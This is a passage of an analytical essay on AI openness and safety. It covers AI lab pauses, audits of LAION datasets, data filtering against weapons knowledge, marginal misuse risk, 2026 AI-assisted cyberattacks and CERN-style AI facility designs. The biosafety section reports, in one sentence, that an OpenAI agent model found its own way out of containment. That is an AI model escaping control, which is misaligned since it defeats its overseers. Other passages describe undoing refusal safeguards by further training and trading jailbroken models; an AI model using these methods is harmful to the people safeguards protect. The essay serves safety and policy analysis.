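The Future of Life Institute had anticipated this pattern a year after its letter, when it wrote that even safety-minded companies experimented until the danger was obvious and only then considered a pause. The 2026 pauses were also far narrower than the one the institute had wanted. Each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long, so the pauses give no evidence about whether rivals would cheat on a joint agreement.

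OpenAI's pause counts against the idea that slowing down and secrecy go together, because the company explained it in some detail. For example, it disclosed that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and that it expected staff to stop any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The hidden danger had developed earlier, inside a private laboratory working at full speed.

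The August pause also bears on Belrose's argument. Safety researchers use the same machines as everyone else, and OpenAI reported that many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, but it was moving safety and alignment work first. A developer can therefore choose to limit the damage to safety research during a pause, though in this case only OpenAI's staff and anyone it invited could benefit.

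The pause letter had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its pauses. The company disclosed the two-week halt only after it was over and mentioned no outside inspector who had confirmed it.

Many people inside the industry wanted better means of checking. The employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,324 signatures when Willison described it on 2 August. The signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Presumably they thought the existing tools were inadequate.

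OpenAI's August pause shows what the tools would have to do. An inspector who measured only how busy the company's chips were might have noticed nothing, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Separating training from ordinary use would not have been enough either, because much of the computing time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at tasks, which is similar to answering customers. The inspector would have needed to know which model was running, on what tasks, and whether its weights were changing. A company would have to give the inspector access to this information, but it could do so without publishing the model.

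## Whether open models and data make faults easier to find and fix

LAION argued that academics and volunteers would identify and deal with risks sooner if they could study a model's weights and training data. These are two claims, because people can find a fault without being able to repair it. The argument also depends on a claim missing from LAION's petition, that the benefit exceeds the harm other people do with the same weights. LAION's own data are a good test of both finding and repairing faults, because outsiders have examined them repeatedly since 2021.

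### Auditing the captions

In late summer 2021, LAION released LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, with a public search page. Users soon complained that harmless queries returned pornography. By October, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had confirmed this in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) for queries such as "aunty" and "Latina". They had also found racist slurs and images of sexual violence.

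They also tested LAION's safety tags, which rated each image as unsafe, uncertain or unlikely to be unsafe. They collected 34,516 entries whose captions contained "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. Of these, 11,782 also had a term associated with pornography in the caption or web address, yet LAION had tagged only 164 of them as unsafe. The test was crude because the list of terms included "hot", which a simple text match would also find in "photo" and "hotel", so many of the 11,782 were probably harmless. The images the searches returned are stronger evidence against the tags.

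For LAION-5B, LAION replaced the tags with a score from 0 to 1, produced by a new classifier. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then checked whether the larger collection was any cleaner. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, by sampling 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files in which LAION distributed the two. A program called pysentimiento estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aimed at a particular group or aggressive. The team then calculated

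hate content rate = 100 × (captions scoring above 0.5) / (captions checked)

The rate was 0.298 per cent in the smaller collection and 0.344 per cent in the larger one, or roughly 8 million captions in all of LAION-2B-en. The central estimates give an increase of about 15 per cent. The team cautiously put it at about 12 per cent, comparing the top of the smaller collection's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's.

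Birhane and colleagues concluded that scale makes hateful content worse, but they mentioned another possible cause. LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP score for including a pair from 0.3 to 0.28, which may have let in poorer captions. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because pysentimiento rated a headline about taxes and illegal immigrants 90 per cent likely to be hateful. The comparison between the two collections is more reliable, since the same program scored both.

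The audit did find a fault that LAION had missed. LAION's classifier checked only images, so it passed inoffensive pictures with violent or hateful captions. After the auditors removed everything the classifier flagged as unsafe, about 0.24 per cent of the remaining captions were still likely to be hateful. Someone using an image generator through an API might have seen the effects of such captions but could not have read them. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the audit, also tested models trained on the two collections. It found that they classified people, especially Black men, in racist and dehumanizing ways, and that this too got worse with the larger dataset.

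A company that keeps its models closed can also find faults in them. Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M, noticed that the model favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes, and did not release it to the public, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). But a company that audits itself chooses what to test and which results to publish.

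The audit was expensive even though the data was open. Downloading LAION-2B-en requires 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and colleagues could not afford to download and examine all the images. They pointed out that assembling such a dataset takes less money and effort than checking it, and they hoped that regulators and funders would provide computing power for independent auditors. They agreed on this with LAION, whose data they were criticizing.

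### Tracing a model's bias to its data

The researcher in the earlier example needed to see the training data to learn why CLIP linked doctors with men. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind on a much larger scale. The team recovered about 376 million of the dataset's images, used software to find the people in them, and labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million figures.

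They then took thousands of words for social roles and other categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated how often pictures with that word in their captions showed women rather than men, and measured how much more closely CLIP associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. They fitted a straight line to predict the model's bias from the bias in the data. With the larger set of words and three sets of test pictures, the line accounted for 57, 64 and 71 per cent of the variation in the model's bias between words. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for about 64 per cent.

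The labels also showed that, in pictures whose captions contained words about crime, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected from their share of the whole dataset. People who looked Black appeared about one and a half times as often as expected, and people who looked white appeared 22 per cent less often.

These results give a developer something specific to change, which a test of the finished model cannot do. But they do not prove that changing the data would remove the bias, because Girrbach and colleagues did not rebalance the pictures and train a new CLIP. Their attempt to predict ethnic bias was inconclusive because too few captions about relevant roles accompanied pictures of non-white people. The labels are also partly subjective. Two human annotators agreed with each other about ethnicity only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

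### Links to images of child abuse

The most serious fault took longer to confirm. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online technology. He said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that somebody outside Stanford had told him about suspicious entries in September after failing to get anyone to act. This person had noticed keywords in the image descriptions, according to *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023).

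Ordinary volunteers could not lawfully have searched for such images to follow up the tip. Thiel therefore had to check the links without anyone at Stanford viewing or downloading the pictures. He sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's visual fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Checking all 5.85 billion links at the service's default speed of five a second would have taken 37 years, so he began with the entries that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be unsafe.

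The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the numerical descriptions of images in LAION's data to select hundreds of thousands of related entries for scanning. Another child safety organisation, Thorn, supplied a classifier to look for images not yet in any database. Finally, Thiel compared the exact fingerprints that LAION had published for its images with a list held by the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

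The Register reported that the study covered more than 32 million entries. It found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside checkers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The confirmed links make up about one in 5.8 million entries in the full dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably higher, because about 30 per cent of the links he checked no longer worked. He guessed that it was two to five times what he had found.

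Thiel could do this analysis only because LAION had published its links, safety scores and fingerprints, and he said so. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. His study is strong evidence that open data let outsiders find faults that they could not confirm through an API.

The LAION-5B case is weaker evidence that openness helps people find faults quickly. The dataset had been public for more than a year, and 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images on Discord as early as 2021. Thiel thought that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the data if it had consulted a child safety organisation. LAION had used keywords such as "underaged", a legal term that rarely appears in captions and is of little use to an image classifier. A check before release would have worked better than public scrutiny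 afterwards for images that specialists had already identified.

### Eight months of repairs

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg instead of from Stanford, which had known about them for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally tell an organisation about a flaw before they tell the press. Earlier notice would have got the public copy offline sooner but would have done little about copies other people already had.

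The repair was harder than Thiel had expected. If LAION deleted only the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and use the missing entries to find abuse images. LAION (2024) therefore deleted far more than the illegal links. It first compared its data with lists of fingerprints from the Canadian centre, Thiel and the British-based Internet Watch Foundation, and found 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. It removed these along with every entry that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords. This came to about 65 million entries, of which only one in 29,000 was a suspect link.

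LAION never had to open the links. It released the cleaned Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. It called 2,236 an upper limit on links to abuse images known to its partners, and said that most of the links Stanford had not confirmed were probably dead. That is reasonable for known images, but LAION relied on exact fingerprints, which stop matching if someone resizes or crops a picture. This check would have missed any altered copy that Thiel had not already found, and any image unknown to LAION's partners. The wider deletion probably removed some links to both kinds of image.

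Openness helped with fixing the fault as well as finding it. LAION had computed its fingerprints for a different safety problem, after Nicholas Carlini and other researchers studied how an attacker might poison a public dataset by changing the images behind its links. The fingerprints let LAION identify the suspect entries without looking at them.

The repaired dataset is somewhat less open, however, because people have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions on its use before downloading it. Girrbach and colleagues share their gender and ethnicity labels only on request. Researchers who depend on open data have thus accepted that access to some material needs to be controlled.

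### Copies that nobody can recall

LAION urged everyone who had the old dataset to delete or clean it, but could not force them to. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that open datasets in general are hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the actual data.

The models trained on the old data were a bigger problem, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had released. Thiel told Hendrix that people had probably built thousands of models on it, many to produce sexual images. Thiel wrote in his report that the illegal pictures probably influenced the model, but he did not consider them the main cause of the problem. He wrote that the model could also combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex.

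Stability AI had already made a safer version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, by filtering unsafe images out of the training data, but many users disliked the results and went back to version 1.5, according to The Register. Stability AI said it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway eventually removed it from Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies on people's own computers.

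The comparison with ordinary open-source software holds only when users want a fault fixed. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that developers of the Linux operating system repaired more than a thousand security flaws in its core in one month. People who run Linux want those repairs because the flaws endanger them, but someone who uses an image generator to abuse others does not want a repair that would prevent the abuse. Open release helps with faults that harm the user, such as biased results in a hospital's software, but it cannot force people to accept a correction when they benefit from the fault.

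A company that hosts a closed model can block requests or check outputs for all its users at once. Thiel acknowledged this advantage, but still wanted companies to let outsiders audit their training data. Outsiders can find faults more easily in open systems, but developers can more easily impose repairs on closed ones if they choose to. The discovery did not necessarily encourage openness. Thiel said later versions of Stable Diffusion were safer, but that developers had disclosed less about how they trained them.

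### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because nobody can repair every copy of a released model, some researchers try to prevent faults before release. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. This often hides an ability without removing it, and someone with the weights can restore it with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing defences. They tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would better resist such attempts.

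The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. It trained one on the original data and the others on data from which it had filtered out documents related to biological weapons. In the stricter version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training text. In another version, the program sent such documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

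The team tested the filtered models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences.

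The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found a second defence that helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, so stronger ones might infer some of what the filter had removed. Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers who might need it.

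The team could not have run this experiment through an API, because they had to choose the model's training data from the start. A company could have done it privately, but O'Brien and colleagues released the models, data and code so that others could attack the defence too. This is the kind of safety research that LAION hoped for, and it is directly relevant to the main objection to open weights.

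Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations for each of these models, around a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. On the earlier assumptions, JUWELS Booster could train one in about 14 hours, so the work did not need 100,000 chips. A larger machine would help test whether the method still works on models as capable as the leading ones.

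### Measuring what a release adds

People who misuse an open model might have done the same harm without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it increases harm from deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies" such as web search.

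Suppose criminals use open models in 40 attacks. Without those models, they would carry out 30 of the attacks with a closed model and give up on the other 10. The marginal risk is then 10 attacks, not 40. This invented example shows why a count of attacks involving open models overstates how many attacks the models added. The count can also miss that the other 30 attacks might have been slower, more expensive or easier to stop with a closed model.

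*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. An analyst first sets out the threat, the risk that would exist without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and other misuses, they found that most had not clearly measured the added risk. They gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low added risk, but expected such judgements to change as models and defences improved.

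### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks are another good case for the method. The threat is that criminals use AI agents to break into companies and public bodies through known weaknesses. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software designed to test an organisation's own defences. The agency singled out a program called Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

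Without open models, some attackers could switch to the resellers, which give them unauthorized access to closed models. Others already misuse closed models directly. Defenders of open models can cite Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), which reported in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required too much technical skill and computing power. People on hacker forums compared models and traded ways around their safeguards, while underground markets sold versions of leading models with the safeguards already defeated.

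This reply shows that keeping weights secret does not prevent misuse. Open models could still add to the risk, because a company that detects an attacker can close the account, study what happened and strengthen its safeguards for everyone, while nobody can cut off a person running a model on a private server. Axios' finding also predates the rise the NCSC described by two months, and the technical obstacles it mentions become smaller when ready-made programs carry out most of an attack.

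Existing defences limit the harm from either kind of model. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, though future programs might be quieter. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough. A small organisation that is years behind on updates cannot fix everything in the week that an attacker's agent finds it.

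There is little evidence on how much open models help attackers. Martin's report does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, or cover what the attackers would have done otherwise. Comparisons of the models' abilities are more informative. Lawfare described an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were one or two months older. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* later reported a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that open models could soon hack about as well as specialized closed systems.

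Open models therefore probably add some risk of routine attacks, chiefly by making them cheaper and harder to cut off, although part of that risk would remain without open models because attackers could use resold access to closed ones. Open models could add much more risk if they match the closed models that companies offer only to vetted customers, since attackers would then gain an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. Filtering the training data is unlikely to help as much here as it did with biology, because finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

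Open models also help defenders, as the companies behind the July 2026 letter emphasized. A hospital can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many defenders use the models and how soon they act on what they find. Nobody has measured this well enough to give a general answer.

The balance looks worse for sexual images. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, found that people had already used open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. Thiel told Hendrix about at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. Hosted services can block such requests, so the effect of making a model freely downloadable is easier to see here than in hacking. Thiel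 considered the models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a pretty clear net negative", although his own research had depended on LAION's openness.

### Publishing data without weights

The audits of LAION's collections relied mainly on open data, whereas the misuse of Stable Diffusion and Kimi relies on open weights. The scale of access in the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists data and weights as separate parts of a release. If a company published its training data but withheld the weights, auditors could do most of what Birhane, Thiel and Girrbach did, and test the finished model through an API. An attacker would still have to pay to train a model. Developers of open-weight models usually do the reverse, so people can misuse the weights while auditors lack the data that would help explain the model's faults.

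Some safety research still requires access to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues had to change their models' weights to test whether the models resisted further training, and outsiders need the weights to repeat the test. The risk of publishing weights is low for a small model, but the same experiment on a very capable one could produce a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

Open data also carry risks. LAION-5B gave people links to illegal images, and after Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children, LAION removed those too. According to PetaPixel, Thiel said that a scrape of the whole internet should have been "confined to a research operation", if made at all, and that LAION should not have released it without far more careful checks. Giving access only to vetted auditors would have met part of that objection and still allowed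 his study.

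## Whether a CERN-like facility can be both open and secure

LAION wanted experts to do the riskiest work in secured laboratories, but it also called these "transparent open-source AI safety labs". It therefore expected them to keep dangerous work contained while being open about it. CERN offers little guidance on how to do both, because its founders chose a subject that needed hardly any secrecy.

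### Why CERN can publish its results

European governments founded CERN by treaty and fund it jointly. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954, gives each member state one vote and up to two delegates on a governing Council. The Council bases each country's contribution on its average national income over three years. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Staff share a site in Geneva that has extended into France since a 1965 agreement (CERN, 2017).

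The Convention also bars CERN from work for military requirements and says its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". A member state may withhold information if sharing it would harm its security, but this protects only information the state already has. CERN has no right to keep its own discoveries secret, and an AI facility would need one.

CERN's founders could accept such an open rule because of their choice of subject, explained Lew Kowarski, a physicist who had directed one of the groups that planned the laboratory, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). After the Second World War, he wrote, atomic energy made the public readier to spend money on physics but also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The founders looked for a field close enough to uranium fission to benefit national programmes, but far enough away to avoid the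 secrecy. They chose high-energy physics, which studies what happens when very fast particles collide.

CERN never had to reconcile openness with dangerous research, because governments did that research elsewhere. LAION wanted to build the most capable AI systems, whereas a centre that closely followed CERN's example would only study related problems, such as how to interpret or test those systems.

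### What carries over to AI

Cost sharing is the part of the CERN model that applies best to AI. By about 1950, no European country was willing to pay for leading high-energy physics alone, and universities now face a similar problem with large AI models. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 essay, *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, that small groups of universities sharing a computer centre would not solve it. They might raise $10 million to $100 million, which he thought was at least ten times too little. He wanted a centre costing several billion dollars, with a permanent staff and thousands of participating academic laboratories.

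A treaty takes time, however. Nearly five years passed between the first public proposal for a European laboratory, in December 1949, and the Convention's entry into force. The founders saved some time by setting up a small provisional organisation to draw up plans while governments negotiated. An AI centre could do the same. It could also build faster, as Elliot Jones argued in an essay for the British think tank Chatham House, published in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024). More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, whereas a computing centre can add GPUs and servers in batches.

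AI hardware also ages much faster than CERN's. CERN's Proton Synchrotron first ran in 1959 and, after many upgrades, still supplies particles to newer machines. AI chips lose about four-fifths of their value in five years, according to the formula used earlier for LAION's facility. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a European centre would cost €31.5 billion over three years, including €18 billion for 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 superchips and the network between them. Replacing the chips and network once at the same prices would cost more than the Large Hadron Collider's lifetime cost, which Baldi puts at roughly $10 billion. Member states would have to agree to keep buying machines. A treaty helps with this, since Irgens and Hoos count treaty-bound funding among the reasons for CERN's success.

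CERN's scientific purpose fits an AI facility less well. Its Convention confines CERN to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. Baldi argued that AI is also a fundamental science, and that understanding it is as necessary for safe AI as fluid dynamics is for safe aircraft. That is a good reason for scientists to have a large machine of their own. But LAION also wanted models that small firms and government offices could use, and Jones pointed out that some risks appear only when somebody puts a system to a particular use. A laboratory that ran only technical tests would miss those risks.

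The biggest difference between CERN and a similar facility for AI is that a trained model is both a research result and a finished product. In a notice in Kowarski's history, CERN claims no rights over the inventions described there and offers them free to manufacturers. CERN could be this generous because useful inventions were by-products, and a company usually had to do a lot more work before it could sell anything. A company could download a language model's weights and have customers using them the same day.

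That would put the centre in competition with companies, as Baldi acknowledged. He suggested involving them in costs, hardware, data, training and security. Jones worried that large companies might then capture the centre. The centre and the companies would also compete for staff. The Centre for Future Generations budgeted an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 employees.

A rule against military work would also be less effective at an AI facility than at CERN. CERN can refuse military contracts and still publish everything because an army can do little with a measurement of the Higgs boson. If an AI facility published its model weights, an army could download them even if the facility had refused to work for it.

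### Biosafety levels as a model

The biological laboratories that LAION took as its model commonly use four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless bacteria used in teaching | Ordinary benches and good hygiene |
| 2 | *Salmonella* and other causes of mostly treatable illness | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that may create fine droplets |
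| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria and others that can cause serious disease through the air | Controlled entry, inward airflow, and enclosed cabinets for all open handling |
| 4 | Ebola virus and other deadly agents with few or no treatments | An isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets |

Laboratory staff choose a biosafety level before work starts by assessing the organism and the planned procedures. They can do this because they usually know which organism they have. Developers of a large AI model often learn what it can do only by testing it during or after training, so they may be nearly finished with a project when they find that it belongs at a higher level.

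Containment also works differently for a model, because a model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours and leave the original in place. Inward airflow stops a virus that drifts, but a model working as an agent may search for a way out and find one by itself, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026.

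For its plan, the Centre for Future Generations adopted a scale for protecting AI models designed by the American think tank RAND. RAND defined the scale's five levels by the attackers each would probably stop, from amateurs with about $1,000 to the most capable states spending about $1 billion on a top-priority operation. The centre proposed levels 1 and 2 for open research and levels 3 and 4 for sensitive work. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, but not their top-priority ones. A model that could help with a biological weapon might well attract a top-priority operation, and the centre accepted that it might eventually need level 5.

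Even a perfectly contained facility would have to decide what to publish, which biologists have also found difficult. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They worked in high-containment laboratories, but biosafety levels cover how to handle a virus, not what to publish about it. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published.

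### A model that could help with a biological weapon

Suppose LAION's facility is two-thirds of the way through training an open-source language model. Staff test a saved copy and find that it gives a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, well beyond what web searches or existing models offer.

Someone has to decide immediately whether to stop the run, but neither LAION's petition nor Schuhmann's later plan for a board specifies who could do so. If this was an ordinary project, outside researchers may have already downloaded earlier versions of the model. Even if the staff moved it into the strictest laboratory, they might not know where all the copies were.

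Schuhmann and colleagues give only two tests that might apply to releasing a model, "broad scientific consensus" and "regulations from democratic institutions". They used the consensus test to choose which harmful developments the laboratories should study, not which models to release. If it were applied to release, the dozen or so people who perhaps know about the result would have to show the evidence to hundreds of scientists, some of whom would want to try the model themselves. News that the file exists would soon reach people who might steal it. The regulations test leaves the decision to rules that nobody had written.

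The facility must then decide whether to release the weights. LAION promised to make its models open source, which in this case would mean giving the public a tool for making weapons. It also wanted experts to contain high-risk developments, which would mean withholding the weights. Withholding them is surely closer to what LAION intended, but the petition has no rule that containment overrides the promise of openness, and no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before containment applies.

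Even if the facility withheld the model's weights, it would still have to decide which safety results to publish. The staff could safely announce that the model had failed a test, and describe a defence in general terms. They would have to keep the exact questions and answers secret, because these could help an attacker.

Publishing the training data and code would be a less obvious danger. Anyone with enough computing power could use them to train the model again. Cottier and colleagues' estimate puts the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's at $40 million, which a government could afford but a lone criminal could not. If the cost falls at the same rate as the value of AI hardware, the same run would cost about $8 million five years later, even without better training methods. Withholding the weights therefore delays others from obtaining the model, but the delay is shorter if everything else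 is public.

### Releasing models in stages

LAION's proposal would be much stronger with a rule for staged release. Every training run above a certain size would start in the secure area, whatever its purpose. Before each run, the facility would publish which abilities it planned to test for and which results would block release. Outside reviewers would check the tests. If the model passed, the facility would publish its weights, code and data. If it failed, the facility would keep the weights on its own machines and publish as much about its methods as it could without making the model easy to rebuild.

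Others have proposed or adopted parts of such a rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of open-weight release based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or deploying it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also submit a safety report before release and protect the model until they publish or retire it.

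In the weapons example, the run would stop and no outsider would have a copy. The staff could then remove the relevant biology from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and train a safer version for release. Repeating a GPT-4-sized run would take only about a week on LAION's large machine, so this precaution would cause a fairly short delay. The staff would still have to check that the filtering worked on a model of that size.

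This fix gives up much of what LAION wanted. If the best model failed the tests, small firms would not control its weights, and researchers could study it only on the facility's computers, after being vetted. They could still look inside the model and examine its data, which is more than OpenAI allowed with GPT-4. But LAION itself began with a schoolteacher and some volunteers from an online chat group, and a similar group might not get permission.

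CERN's voting rules would also need to change. Its Council decides most matters by a simple majority, so 12 of the 23 member states that Chatham House counts could outvote the other 11. That is reasonable for a budget, which members can revise the next year, but they can't reverse the release of a dangerous model's weights. A release should require a large majority, and a small number of members should be able to delay it.

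*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan of this kind. Political representatives of the member countries would approve important decisions about training and release, advised by a board of independent experts. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had paid. In-house teams would usually build the large foundation models, which would limit the number of early copies.

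They would release models in three ways, depending on the danger:

- Less capable models would be open source.
- For models too dangerous to publish, approved companies would get the weights in exchange for funding the research.
- For models with extreme security risks, the centre would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

The model in the example would presumably belong in the last group. The public would probably learn of the danger, since Petropoulos and colleagues want public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. Customers might still use the model if the centre could block dangerous requests. They do not specify the exact test result that would move a model from one group to the next. The centre's leaders and the expert board would set it in a safety framework.

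Licensing weights to companies looks like the weakest part of the plan, because each company that holds a copy is another place to steal them from. The risk can add up even if every company protects its copy well. To use invented figures, if 20 companies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single copy.

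Petropoulos and colleagues thought that selling access to the most dangerous models might more than cover the cost of the research. A centre short of funds would then have a financial reason to keep a model closed when the safety evidence was unclear. Their expert board, which the centre's managers would not control, could help by publishing the reasons for its decisions.

### Closed centres that use the same name

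CERN controls who can use its machines but publishes the results. People who cite CERN as a model often have only one of these features in mind. In *Protect society*, a Change.org petition, a private citizen quoted the pause letter and asked that all further AI development take place in a secure "CERN-like facility" under tight government control. LAION used the same comparison to argue for openness.

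Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) designed a closed centre in detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They cited CERN as a precedent for concentrating a technology in one place and controlling access to it. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They proposed that member states ban everyone else from training runs above a limit, and suggested 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so LAION's facility could not legally have trained the kind of model LAION wanted.

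Staff would work in isolated groups on computers cut off from the internet. They would sign non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. If a model showed signs of dangerous abilities during training, the consortium would stop the run. It would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more capable. It would share scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, after checking them for danger.

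Hausenloy and colleagues answer the weapons example more clearly than LAION does. The training would stop, the weights would stay inside the consortium, and outsiders would get only what had passed review. But few outsiders could check whether the consortium had missed a fault or misused its monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing safety research could slow it down and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They also leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the worldwide ban the design depends on.

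Chatham House considered a less ambitious centre that would study companies' models instead of building its own. It could negotiate access to the models and their training data, compare them, and publish tests and auditing tools. Companies would keep their weights, so the centre could be open about its methods without releasing a model. But some tests might require a copy of the model, and Jones noted the concern that copies could spread before anyone had tested them properly. The essay sets no rule for what the centre should do if it finds a dangerous ability. The centre could warn the company and the government, but it would need legal powers to stop a release.

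Baldi's centre would build the most powerful models and study their safety. He wanted democratic countries to share the cost and agree on safety standards, though he thought national security might lead the United States to build it alone. He left open whether the centre should deploy its models or earn money from them, and he gave no rule for handling dangerous ones. His comparison with a telescope makes this omission easy to overlook. Astronomers can publish a picture of a galaxy without giving anyone a new ability, but Baldi's scientists would build the models they studied, and publishing those could give other people new abilities.

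| Design | Who would build advanced models | What the centre would publish | What it would do with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues, 2023 | A public facility, alongside companies | Models, safety results and, for researchers, training data | Study it in a secured laboratory, with no rule on releasing the weights |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Only the consortium | Discoveries and research that pass a security review | Stop training and keep the weights |
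| Chatham House, 2024 | Mainly companies | Tests, auditing tools and datasets | No rule stated |
| Baldi, 2024 | A public centre, in competition with companies | Not specified | No rule stated |
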